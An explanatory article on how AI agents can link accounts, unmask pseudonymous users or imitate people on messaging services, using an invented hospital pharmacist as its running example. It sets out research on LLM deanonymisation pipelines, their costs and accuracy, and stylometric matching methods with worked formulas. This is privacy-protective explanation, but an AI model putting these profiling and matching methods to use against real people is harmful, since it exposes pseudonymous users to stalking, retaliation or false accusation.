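# How AI agents can identify or imitate people on messaging platforms, and how to protect against it

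## Levels of private messaging and who can observe them

People often use more than one identity on messaging services, such as a full name with colleagues, a nickname with strangers and something more casual with friends. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write it) that can use tools, search, remember and act over many steps with little supervision. With enough of a person's messages, an agent may work out that two accounts belong to the same person, find that person's name, or write messages that pass as theirs. How well it can do this depends first of all on what it can see, which varies greatly between kinds of chat.

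Hanne, an invented user, is a hospital pharmacist. She writes to colleagues in a work chat under her full name. In an open group of several thousand sea swimmers, she goes by "tidewrack" and sometimes complains about night shifts and a manager she never names. "Tidewrack" is a pseudonym, a lasting account name with no public link to a legal identity. She also has an encrypted chat with her oldest friend, Jonas, full of half-sentences and jokes that nobody at the hospital would follow. Hanne has no great secrets, but she would rather her manager didn't find her posts in the swimming group and nobody wrote to Jonas pretending to be her.

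*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory of privacy that fits Hanne's case, called contextual integrity. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting. Whether a flow is suitable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and which rule people in that setting normally follow. The same complaint from Hanne is harmless among swimmers but could lose her a promotion if it appeared in the work chat. AI agents matter here because they and the companies behind them are new receivers.

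### From open groups to encrypted chats

Open channels and groups offer the least privacy. Anyone can join, and on some services anyone can read without joining, so a stranger's agent can see what the members see and copy years of messages. A closed group restricts who can join, but any member can still copy the conversation. Hanne's work chat is a closed group, and the hospital may have its own access to it, depending on the product and how the hospital has set it up.

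One-to-one chats look equally private on screen whether or not the company running them can read them. TikTok can read its users' chats, though *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, only trained staff with a demonstrated need may do so. Instagram used to offer encrypted chats to users who switched them on, but it ended that option on 8 May 2026, according to CADE's *Instagram ended support for encrypted chats in May 2026*. Brian Long, who runs a firm that trains organisations to resist AI-powered attacks, told Gioino that a platform's safety team cannot warn people about a scam in messages it cannot see. This is a drawback of encryption, but the access that might help a service catch someone posing as Hanne also lets it read Hanne's own messages.

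End-to-end encryption allows only the devices of the people in a conversation to decrypt its messages. Dawn lists Signal, iMessage and Google Messages among the apps that apply it by default, while Telegram makes it optional. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that every message passes through the platform on its way to the recipient, and the platform could ordinarily read it there. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles the text before sending it, and only the recipient's device holds the secret key that unscrambles it. An outsider should be unable to tell even which letter a message begins with or whether it contains a given word, but the formal definition does not require hiding the message's length.

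Encryption does not hide most metadata, which is information about a message other than its content, such as its sender, recipient, time and size. Services with equally good encryption differ widely in how much metadata they leave exposed. In its European privacy policy, WhatsApp (2026) lists the times at which a user sends and receives messages, the internet address of the connection, the phone model and the battery level. Group names, descriptions and profile pictures are unencrypted, so the company can see them. On a help page, WhatsApp says it does not log who everyone is messaging. It says it can see who is writing to whom once it has identified abuse, and that it sometimes receives legal orders for this information.

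Signal, a nonprofit whose encryption protocol WhatsApp also uses, holds much less. A US grand jury subpoenaed Signal about 37 phone numbers, asking only when each account was created and when it last connected. Signal (2026) answered that seven of the numbers had no account and that it had nothing for the relevant period on 24 more. It supplied what it had on the remaining six. Signal's running list of such cases, *Government Requests*, includes another subpoena from the same court in November 2026.

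Mozilla's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* describes WhatsApp's disappearing messages, which the app deletes for everyone after a period the user chooses. This limits how much message history a thief or a careless friend can expose later, but it doesn't delete copies that someone made before the message disappeared.

An AI assistant in a chat adds another reader. In WhatsApp, any participant in a group chat can address Meta's assistant. The digital-rights group EFF explains that messages between people stay end-to-end encrypted, but messages to the assistant do not, and Meta may use those for purposes such as training AI. When the assistant summarizes unread messages, their text instead goes to a system on Meta's servers called Private Processing, which, according to WhatsApp, keeps Meta and WhatsApp from reading it. Such systems can rely on hardware built so that even its owner cannot observe the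 computation inside, which Knodel and colleagues compare to a lockbox. Users have to trust that this hardware works. EFF notes both the issues that two audits found in Meta's system and what the company had done to fix them.

The table sets out who can ordinarily see what, before anyone leaks anything. "Encrypted" in it means end-to-end encrypted.

| Observer | Open group or channel | Closed group, not encrypted | One-to-one chat, not encrypted | Encrypted chat or group | Encrypted chat with an AI assistant |
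|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Content, account names, times | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Group members | Content, account names, times | Content, account names, times | Does not apply | Content, account names, times | The same, plus shared exchanges with the assistant |
| The correspondent | Does not apply | Does not apply | Content and times | Content and times | The same, plus shared exchanges with the assistant |
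| The service | Content and metadata | Content and metadata | Content and metadata | Metadata only, and how much varies | Metadata, plus what people tell an assistant that the service runs |
| A network observer | Content by joining; timing and volume of traffic | Timing and volume of traffic | Timing and volume of traffic | Timing and volume of traffic | Timing and volume of traffic |
| Software on the device | Whatever it has permission to read | The same | The same | The same | The same |
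| The assistant's provider | Public posts, like anyone else | Nothing, unless a member passes text on | Nothing, unless either person passes text on | Nothing, unless a participant passes text on | What people send to the assistant, unless a sealed system handles it |

A stranger who has Hanne's phone number or username may see her WhatsApp profile photo and when she was last online, depending on her settings. A network observer is someone positioned between her phone and the service, such as the operator of the hospital wifi. They may also learn which app she uses. This reveals little about her if many different kinds of people use the app, but Knodel and colleagues point out that if most users belong to one political community, merely having the app suggests a person's politics, however good the encryption.

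### What encryption leaves open

Jonas can read everything Hanne sends him, and no technical measure could allow that while stopping him from showing her messages to someone else. He can take screenshots, and he can export a chat, which puts a long stretch of conversation into a form that an AI agent can use immediately. WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) presents a setting that blocks exports, automatic media downloads and the use of messages for AI features. It is off by default, and in a one-to-one chat either person can switch it off again, with a notice to the other. A less obvious risk is that Jonas may back up his chats to a cloud account without encrypting the backup, which stores a copy of Hanne's messages there whatever settings she has chosen on her own phone.

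A newer problem is software that reads messages on the device. In an interview covered in The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Signal's president discussed a prediction by the head of Microsoft AI that an assistant could do a family's Christmas shopping by following the family's group chats. Whittaker said the assistant would need access to a credit card, a browser, the Signal app, a home address, and a calendar, as well as the ability to message siblings on the user's behalf. An agent with this much access reads messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them, so encryption does not hide them from the agent. Whittaker has an obvious interest here, but Knodel and colleagues make the same technical point from outside the industry. A company can set up phones to pass on readable copies automatically, and most users would find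 this very hard to notice.

Hanne's exposure therefore depends on Jonas's software as well as her own. In May, Meta (2026) announced plans for Side Chat, a feature that would give a WhatsApp user private help with any chat, drawing on the conversation in it. Meta says Private Processing will protect the feature, but Hanne might not know when Jonas was using it. Agents that people run themselves can also be exposed to intruders. CyberInsider reports that a researcher investigating one such agent, Clawdbot, found hundreds of control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. An intruder who gets into one may be able to access whatever the agent can read.

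### Linking, naming and imitating

Observers can harm Hanne in three ways, each requiring different material. Account linking means establishing that two accounts belong to the same person, whether or not anyone learns who that person is. Deanonymisation means finding the real person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account. Impersonation means producing messages meant to pass as those of a particular real person. An attacker can do any of these without the others. For example, someone could pose as tidewrack among the swimmers without knowing that tidewrack is a pharmacist.

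An observer needs traces of both accounts to link them. A colleague who also belongs to the swimming group has these, as does a stranger if Hanne has made enough about herself public elsewhere. The service may not need to compare texts, because two accounts can share a phone or an address book; WhatsApp's policy mentions identifiers that link Meta products used on the same device or account. Some users link their accounts themselves, for example by adding WhatsApp to Meta's Accounts Center, which Mozilla notes allows Meta to use WhatsApp metadata for advertising. Software on Hanne's phone can detect that both accounts are open there. A network observer has only the timing and volume of traffic, which are much weaker evidence.

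Strangers and the service would have to work out who tidewrack is, but Jonas already knows and could simply tell someone. The obstacle for strangers used to be the effort involved, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that running its AI agent cost between one and four dollars per profile. The paper also distinguishes attackers who start from an account and want a name from those who start from a known person and look for a hidden account, as a stalker or Hanne's manager might.

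If the service already holds a user's phone number or email address, a court can order it to disclose them, which can identify the user without any AI. The Intercept (2026) obtained a copy of a subpoena that gave Reddit until 14 April to hand over a wide range of personal data on one user, a critic of US immigration enforcement. Federal agents had been trying to identify the user for more than a month.

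To imitate Hanne, an attacker needs samples of her writing, preferably messages to the person they want to fool. Jonas has her messages to him, and so does anyone who gets hold of his exported chat or runs software on either phone. An AI assistant's provider has any passages people sent to the assistant, if it can read them. The messaging service would have the whole conversation if the chat were unencrypted. A stranger who has read only the swimming group could probably imitate tidewrack fairly well, but would have to guess how Hanne writes to Jonas, and Jonas would have a fair chance of noticing.

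### Measuring success, and two older results

Researchers score attempts at linking and naming by precision, the share of an attacker's guesses that are correct, and recall, the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly finds. Suppose 100 members of the swimming group have a public profile that would give away their names. An agent names 50 of them, gets 45 right, and makes no guess about the rest. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its recall is 45 out of 100, or 45%. The five people wrongly named may be blamed for a stranger's posts. An attacker can usually raise precision by guessing only when very confident, but will then find fewer people, so Lermen and colleagues report recall at a fixed precision, such as 90% or 99%. If the group also contains people who have no public profile to find, any guess about them is wrong, which lowers precision but not recall.

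Researchers could identify people from harmless facts long before language models existed. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later took film ratings that Netflix had released without names and matched some of them to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films per person. Their method gave more weight to agreement on obscure films than on popular ones, and it accepted the best match only if it scored high enough. Both results rest on what researchers call micro-data, which are small personal facts, tastes or habits that identify nobody alone but can do so in combination. For years this did little harm to accounts like tidewrack, because the methods needed tidy tables of ratings or dates. Turning someone's rambling posts into such a table took a skilled investigator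 hours, but a language model can now do it.

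## Linking accounts through what people write about

Over three years in the swimming group, tidewrack has mentioned that she works in health care, that her job involves medicines, that she trained abroad, and that she owns a retired racing greyhound. Suppose 400,000 adults live close enough to swim there. If one in twenty works in health care, 20,000 people still fit. If one in forty of those handles medicines, 500 fit, and if one in twenty-five of those trained abroad, 20 do. Perhaps one of the 20 has a greyhound. These numbers are made up, but scattered details do identify people this way, because each one reduces the number of people who fit all the others. Details that tend to go together reduce it less. Once an observer knows that someone works in a hospital, learning that she works night shifts adds little.

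*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that tried to identify the users behind anonymised ChatGPT conversations from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 possible users. In one conversation, hints about location and affiliation left a broad set of candidates. The person's role and research topic narrowed it to a particular group or field, and clues about publications left only a few people. The agent then compared the timing of events in the chat with public career histories and correctly named one member of the research group. Most of the other conversations contained too little information to identify anyone, and the agent could only narrow down the candidates somewhat.

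### Knowing someone's traits without knowing their name

A language model can often infer a stranger's traits even when it can't identify the stranger. Yuntao Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating language-model agents that extracts sensitive attributes from the posts of pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues report that it gets 85–92% of these attributes right. Such a system might infer from tidewrack's posts that the writer is a health worker in her thirties who trained abroad and lives on a certain stretch of coast.

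Whether that amounts to identifying Hanne depends on how many other people fit the description. Privacy researchers measure this with k-anonymity, where k is the number of people who share the same known traits. Hanne is hidden among 20 people if k is 20, but exposed if k is 1. Du and colleagues reported measures of this kind, and they searched LinkedIn by hand when they wanted to connect a profile to an actual person. AutoProfiler's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often an agent can name the person behind an account.

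A profile can still do harm without a name. A scammer can use it to write a convincing message to tidewrack. Someone who knows Hanne may also recognize her from it. For example, if her manager supervises only one pharmacist who trained abroad, the manager can identify her without any search.

### The four stages of an automated match

Lermen and colleagues treat deanonymisation as a matching problem. The attacker starts with an account or a known person and must either pick the same person from a large set of candidates or decline to guess. Their method has four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate.

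**Extract.** A language model discards posts that reveal nothing about the writer, such as one-word reactions, and condenses the rest into a short profile. In the tests on general Reddit comments, the researchers looked for unusual traits that were likely to last, so a home city or an uncommon hobby was more useful than a recent cold. The choice of forum also counted, because posting in a group for people with a particular illness reveals something about the writer, whatever the post says.

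**Search.** A second program turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. "Hospital pharmacist" and "I check the drug charts on the wards" should end up near each other although they share no words. Comparing these lists takes little computing power, so the attacker can search tens of thousands of candidates and keep only the nearest 15 or 100. However, the nearest candidate is often the wrong one. In one Reddit test, the right person was among the nearest 15 for about 80% of users, and the later stages could not find the remaining 20%.

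In the **Reason** step, a language model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely match or none. In two of the tests, a more capable model then compared the original profile with the chosen match more closely, which takes much less compute than having it read every candidate. Reading the profiles catches differences that an embedding misses. For example, two profiles may both mention pharmacy, cold water and the same coast, but if one writer has just retired and the other has just qualified, they are different people.

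**Calibrate.** The attacker needs to know which matches to trust. In two of the tests, the model that checked each match also gave it a confidence score, and the researchers kept only the matches above a chosen score. In another, they ran a tournament in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and picked the more plausible one. The results gave each match a rating, like a chess player's. A tournament needs many targets at once, so it doesn't help an attacker who is pursuing one person.

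### Matching one set of accounts against another

In the largest test across two sites, Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then had their system search for each person's account among about 89,000 active ones.

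For comparison, they adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method for the Netflix ratings. This version describes each person by a selection from 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and scores two profiles as follows:

similarity = total weight of the attributes they share ÷ total weight of the attributes that either has

weight of an attribute = 1 ÷ log(1 + number of users who have it)

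An attribute that 10 users have therefore counts almost four times as much as one that 10,000 have. The table gives each method's recall among the 987 people at three levels of precision. "Effort" is how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embedding alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
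| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Embeddings alone can help an attacker who accepts one wrong name in ten, but they are almost no help if the attacker accepts only one in a hundred. At the stricter level, most of the improvement comes from adding reasoning. At 99% precision, the full method correctly identified about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five wrong guesses.

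Larger crowds protected people less than one might expect. At 90% precision, the method found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. If recall fell by about nine percentage points with each further tenfold increase in candidates, the method would still find about 45% of people among a million and 27% among 100 million, but nobody has tested it on crowds of that size.

Another test used nothing except opinions about films. Reddit is a discussion site divided into topical communities, and the researchers chose 9,781 users who had posted both in its main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts and reduced each to a list of films, estimated ratings and dates. Overall, the system found only 8.5% of users at 90% precision, but the result depended heavily on how many films a person had discussed on both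 sides:

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Almost half the users had only one film in common between their two halves, and the researchers left out people who had none. So taste in films is a weak clue for most people but a strong one for enthusiasts, and the same is probably true of swimming spots, recipes or football.

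People who worry about an old account sometimes abandon it and open a new one. To simulate this, Lermen and colleagues took 5,000 Reddit users and split each person's comments into an earlier and a later part, leaving out the year in between so that the two parts wouldn't discuss the same news. They then mixed the later parts with those of 5,000 other people. The full method, including the tournament, linked about a third of the users at 99% precision. The older method, which compared the communities people had posted in, linked almost nobody even at 90% precision. A new nickname therefore does little to protect someone who keeps writing about the same life. These were heavy users, with at least 100 comments in each part, so someone who posts twice a month should be harder to link.

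### Naming people by searching the web

In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the set of candidates, but an agent with web access can search for candidates itself. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised the users' posts, removing names, handles and anything else that would lead straight to the owner, but keeping employers, places and interests. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%). It named the wrong person for 25 and mostly declined to answer for the others, so 90% of the names it gave were correct.

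It did less well with two small groups from Reddit. Among 25 users of academic communities whose usernames revealed their real names, it identified 13 correctly and 5 incorrectly. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address while asking for advice on their CVs, it identified 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly. The researchers attribute the low figure to the many posts about software careers that were generic once the direct identifiers were removed, with no employer, project or qualification to search for. Hanne may be hard to identify for the same reason, as long as she posts only about cold water.

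### Interviews that their publishers had anonymised

Interviews are closer to chats than public posts on Reddit or Hacker News are, because one person answers another's questions at length. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 interviews that its AI model had held with professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 in which the scientist discussed published work, and an agent searched the web for matching publications. It found the right publications for six of them. Some were dissertations, which identified the interviewee because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

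Li noticed that some participants had revealed little in any one answer, but the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out more details, which together made their projects easy to recognise. Some interviewees had also criticised their colleagues, as tidewrack criticises her manager. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

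Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on interviews with 33 scientists from the same collection who had talked about their past research. They judged that it named nine correctly. For two others, it named people whose public profiles contradicted the interviews, and for the remaining 22 it gave no name. No list of the participants exists, so the researchers checked the matches by hand and could not confirm them with certainty.

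Scientists who describe their publications are unusually easy to identify. Two attempts to identify people from all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other lines of work, give a better idea of the risk to ordinary professionals. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) accepted a match only if repeated runs of the agent kept arriving at the same person, which left 43 matches (3.4%). *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, a 2026 paper on rewriting such transcripts, kept 53 interviews (4.2%) for which the agent had found verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. More people could be identifiable than either figure suggests, because Wen and Li's rule was strict and they relied mainly on a small model.

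Because they had no list of names, Wen and Li of Northeastern University created 822 simulated interviews about real people. They started with people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives, and collected facts from web pages those people had linked to. For each person, a language model then wrote an interview about using AI at work that didn't give the person's name. Thirty readers tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

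Wen and Li tested 15 set-ups of various AI models, most of them with web search, and blocked search results from the forum the interviewees came from. The best five each named 47.0–48.3% of the interviewees. Finding the right page was the hard part. Once a person's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified that person 91.2% of the time. Three models that anyone can download and run also named 15–28% of interviewees without searching. These models could not have memorised the interviews, which were new, but they had absorbed enough facts about some interviewees to recognise them from the description.

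The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to whether their answers were right. Six of the set-ups with search produced many candidate names, but only 18–45% were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names a model had marked as high confidence, 89–97% were correct. An attacker can apply this filter just by asking the model how sure it is.

### Easy targets and wrong names

Researchers can tell whether an attack has succeeded only if they already know whose accounts they are, which skews the choice of people. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a Hacker News profile has little interest in hiding and has probably been careless about other details too. Lermen and colleagues removed the address but could not make the rest of the person's writing more careful. Splitting one person's history in two avoids this problem, but the halves are likely to resemble each other more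 than an official account resembles a secret one. Wen and Li's interviewees had all chosen to present themselves to the public, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall would probably be lower for the general public. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often with an average person than with an easy target. Wen and Li's results by occupation allow a rough check. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their film credits with large casts. When the models were confident, they were right about 90% of professors and 48% of actors. That is about six wrong names per hundred interviews in both groups.

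So the argument about wrong guesses seems to hold. But the results for the actors count against Lermen and colleagues' further claim that any guess their attack returns is likely to be right, whatever the setting. When there are few correct identifications, the same small number of errors makes up half of the names the attack returns. People who are hard to find are therefore less likely to be exposed, but an accusation against one of them is also less likely to be true. The tests that matched sets of accounts mostly avoided this problem by ensuring that everyone had a true match.

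Published figures may also understate the risk because they come from older models. Lermen and colleagues used language models from 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Wen and Li compared several generations on 143 interviews, in each of which at least one model had identified the speaker. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42.0% of these people with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named up to 95.1%. Search is no longer essential for identifying people who post a great deal. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by very active Reddit users, and it produced the right username for 69% of them, though writing style may have helped as much as subject matter. Figures published in early 2026 are therefore likely to overstate the danger to discreet people at that time and understate how well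 an agent can identify talkative people now.

### What a low price changes

Lermen and colleagues' system makes identifying people cheaper, but they do not claim that it notices things a skilled investigator would miss. An investigator could have spent an afternoon on tidewrack at any time in the past three years, but nobody had a reason to pay for it. The web-searching agent costs one to four dollars per account, which a jealous acquaintance can afford. An organisation could run it on every member of a group of 5,000 for $5,000 to $20,000, without first deciding who was worth investigating. The matching method is cheaper still for large numbers of accounts, because the expensive model reads so few pairs. Much of the work is also summarising, comparing and ranking texts, which looks like ordinary use of a language model.

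A newer study suggests that AI has made investigations in general much cheaper. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), reports on *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, which researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR released on 1 December. In one test, $16 worth of AI work matched what professional private investigators had achieved for almost $300. The researchers also had an agent investigate about 140 volunteers and write a dossier on each, for around $100 per person. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% of them thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. One dossier revealed an affair that the volunteer had believed well hidden. The agent had worked out when two relationships began and ended, and found that they overlapped.

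The volunteers had consented, and the test involved investigating people rather than unmasking accounts. It still matters to pseudonymous users, because once an agent has connected tidewrack to Hanne, it can add three years of that account's posts to everything else it finds under her name.

### What carries over to messaging

No published study appears to have tested these methods on Discord servers, Telegram groups or leaked chats. Applying the results to messaging therefore requires working out which kinds of chat contain similar text and who can read it.

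Chat messages are often shorter than forum posts and depend more on what came before. A thousand messages about when to meet might reveal less about a person than one long post about a bad week at work. But people talk about themselves a great deal when they feel they are in a conversation. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in four countries and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Messages to friends may differ, but they probably don't reveal much less.

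**Open groups** most resemble the forums in the tests. *Topic-wise Exploration of the Telegram Group-verse* (Perlo, 2024) describes a tool that gathered more than 51 million messages from 669 public Telegram groups. An agent could use such a collection to build a profile of tidewrack, much as Lermen and colleagues built profiles from Reddit. Her early messages may reveal the most about her. In Wen and Li's simulated interviews, the answer to the opening question contained almost half of all the personal details revealed, and people often introduce themselves in a similar way when they join a group.

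To get from that profile to a name, the agent must find Hanne somewhere else. If the hospital's website lists its pharmacists and a local newspaper once photographed her with her greyhound, the agent has a good chance of identifying her. If she has almost no public presence, it may find nothing, and her risk is probably closer to that of the ordinary professionals in Anthropic's interviews than to that of the Hacker News users.

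Closed groups keep out strangers' collection tools, but a bot someone has added may pass messages to its operator. *Bots can Snoop* (2024) examined 1,577 Telegram bots and found that 45.5% had access to every message in their groups. Of almost 1.2 million users, 42,508 had encountered the same bot in more than one group. If a bot can see who sent each message, its operator can combine what a person says in all of those groups without comparing texts, because the account is the same. The study measured bots' access and did not test whether their operators could link two different accounts.

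Fellow members are a greater concern for Hanne. A colleague who belongs to both the work chat and the swimming group has text from both of her accounts and only a few dozen candidates to consider. In the LinkedIn test, the method found 82% of people among 100 candidates and 90% among 10, at 90% precision. Everyone in that test had a match among the candidates, whereas tidewrack could be someone from outside the hospital, so a colleague who assumes that she must be one of the pharmacists may accuse the wrong one. Even so, identifying someone may take the fewest details in a closed group of people who know each other.

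**One-to-one chats** are inaccessible to strangers unless someone leaks them, though the operator of an unencrypted service has plenty of text to compare. An exported chat between Hanne and Jonas would give an agent years of details about ordinary life, written with little of the caution people show in public. A stranger could use the export to search for Hanne's pseudonymous accounts, and might have more success than with her LinkedIn page.

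If another swimmer who knows only her pseudonym messages tidewrack privately, encryption keeps outsiders from reading the chat, but the swimmer may be the one trying to identify her. That person can also ask her questions, which wasn't possible in the attacks on existing posts. The scientists in Anthropic's interviews gave themselves away partly by answering polite requests for a little more detail, and an AI agent can keep up such a conversation for weeks.

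## Recognising a writer by style

Even if tidewrack had never mentioned medicines, night shifts or a greyhound, an observer could compare her writing style with Hanne's. Measuring writing style to compare authors is called stylometry. Researchers use it for authorship attribution, which means choosing the author of a text from many possible people, and authorship verification, which means deciding whether one particular person wrote it. Someone looking for tidewrack among all the staff of a hospital would use attribution. Verification is for cases where there is already a suspect, such as a manager who thinks tidewrack is Hanne.

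Recognising a writer by style relies on people having several ways to word the same thought and tending to keep making the same choices. How well those choices identify someone depends on the amount and kind of text, and chat is one of the harder kinds.

### What stylometry measures

Much of the research starts with function words, such as "the", "but", "of" and "would". Writers need them whatever the subject, and few notice how often they use each one. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey that now covers research up to September 2026, describes an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on set topics. Using the frequencies of 60 function words, a program picked the right one of two students as a text's writer 81.5% of the time. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, it was right 88.1% of the time.

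Other programs count short sequences of characters, including spaces and punctuation, which capture many habits at once. Counting "ise" and "ize" helps to separate British from American spelling, and counting ":)" shows how often someone uses that emoticon. But these counts also reflect subject matter. Wang gives the example of someone who uses "th" unusually often because they write about theatre. A program may then wrongly credit that person with a text about theory.

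Chat has features that novels and newspaper articles mostly lack, such as emoji, stretched words like "sooo", missing full stops, private abbreviations, and uncorrected typing errors. People also differ in whether they send a paragraph as one message or split it into several.

Even function words depend partly on the subject. In a study of Greek newspaper articles about culture and politics, the frequencies of four out of ten common function words varied significantly with the topic. But when the researchers kept only 22 measures that seemed neutral to topic, their program could no longer distinguish the topics but still distinguished the two authors 93% of the time. This suggests that some of a person's style stays the same when the subject changes, at least enough to distinguish between two authors.

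### From messages to a distance

Suppose tidewrack posts this in the swimming group, where the slash marks the end of one message and the start of the next:

> Water was lovely today, but I think the tide turned early... / I'll bring the flask and the cake on Sunday :)

Hanne sends her colleagues this as a single message:

> The delivery is late again, so I think we should ring them... I'll check the stock on ward four tonight

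The table expresses four features of each 20-word sample as numbers. "Typical spread" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much samples of this size vary from person to person. The spreads here are made up.

| Feature | Tidewrack | Hanne at work | Typical spread | Difference ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" per 100 words | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| "..." per 100 words | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Emoticons per 100 words | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
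| Words per message | 10 | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Dividing by the spread puts all the features on the same scale. The distance between the samples is the average of the last column, (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1. Burrows's Delta, a standard measure, works this way, although the original version used only the frequencies of common words.

A distance of 1 means little until the observer has compared tidewrack with other people too. Small changes in wording can also affect it. If Hanne had used "the" once more in place of another word, the distance would have fallen to 0.75. Half of the original distance comes from the length of the messages, and Hanne may write longer ones at work. Real comparisons use far more text and more features. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the writing of different AI models using 150 common words and 16 other features. Even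 two random halves of the same model's texts were about 0.2 apart, so an observer shouldn't expect a distance of zero between texts by the same author.

### Embeddings that group texts by author

The embeddings that Lermen and colleagues used to search for candidates place texts with similar meanings close together, while an authorship embedding is meant to place texts by the same person close together, whatever they are about. To build one, researchers train a neural network on writing from a large number of people, adjusting it so that samples from the same author end up closer together and samples from different authors end up further apart. They don't have to choose in advance which features of style to use, such as commas or emoji.

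LUAR, a well-known system from 2021, combines fixed-length excerpts from one person's texts into a single list of numbers, giving some excerpts more weight than others. An observer can therefore reduce hundreds of chat messages to one list and compare it with the list for another account. However, Wang notes that such a system represents one long document differently from many short messages.

The network may also learn to recognise subjects instead of authors, because people keep returning to the same subjects. In an experiment on Reddit, a network scored pairs of texts on how likely they were to share an author. It scored a same-author pair above a different-author pair 79% of the time when the different authors could come from anywhere in the data, but only 58% of the time when they came from the same conversation. Guessing would give 50%. A network may therefore be less accurate in a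 swimming group, where everyone writes about the tide.

### How much a resemblance is worth

Two accounts can resemble each other because one person runs both or because both write like everybody else. Forensic analysts separate these possibilities with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the text is if this person wrote it than if someone else did:

likelihood ratio = probability of the text if Hanne wrote it ÷ probability of the text if someone else wrote it

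*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) calls the top of this fraction similarity and the bottom typicality. A shared writing habit is weak evidence of common authorship if most people have it.

Suppose tidewrack writes "tmrw" for "tomorrow" and puts a space before question marks. If 60% of Hanne's samples contain "tmrw" but only 3% of other people's do, that habit has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 3 = 20. If the figures for the space are 50% and 5%, its ratio is 10. If the two habits are independent, the combined ratio is 20 × 10 = 200. If people who write "tmrw" also tend to put a space before question marks, the combined ratio is lower.

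A ratio of 200 does not mean that Hanne is almost certainly tidewrack. The observer must combine it with the odds before looking at the style:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If tidewrack must be one of 11 pharmacists and all are equally likely, the odds that it is Hanne start at 1 to 10 and rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If tidewrack could be any of the 500 people on that stretch of coast who handle medicines, the odds start at 1 to 499 and rise to 200 to 499, or about 29%. The writing multiplies the odds by 200 in both cases. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) explains that the forensic analyst's task is to estimate this multiplier, the likelihood ratio. The starting odds have to come from other evidence about the case.

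Most programs don't produce a likelihood ratio directly. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), leading methods give a similarity score, which needs a separate step called calibration. A score of 0.8, for example, doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the same person wrote both texts. To calibrate a score, an analyst uses texts whose authors are known to check how often such a score occurs when the author is the same and how often it occurs when the authors differ.

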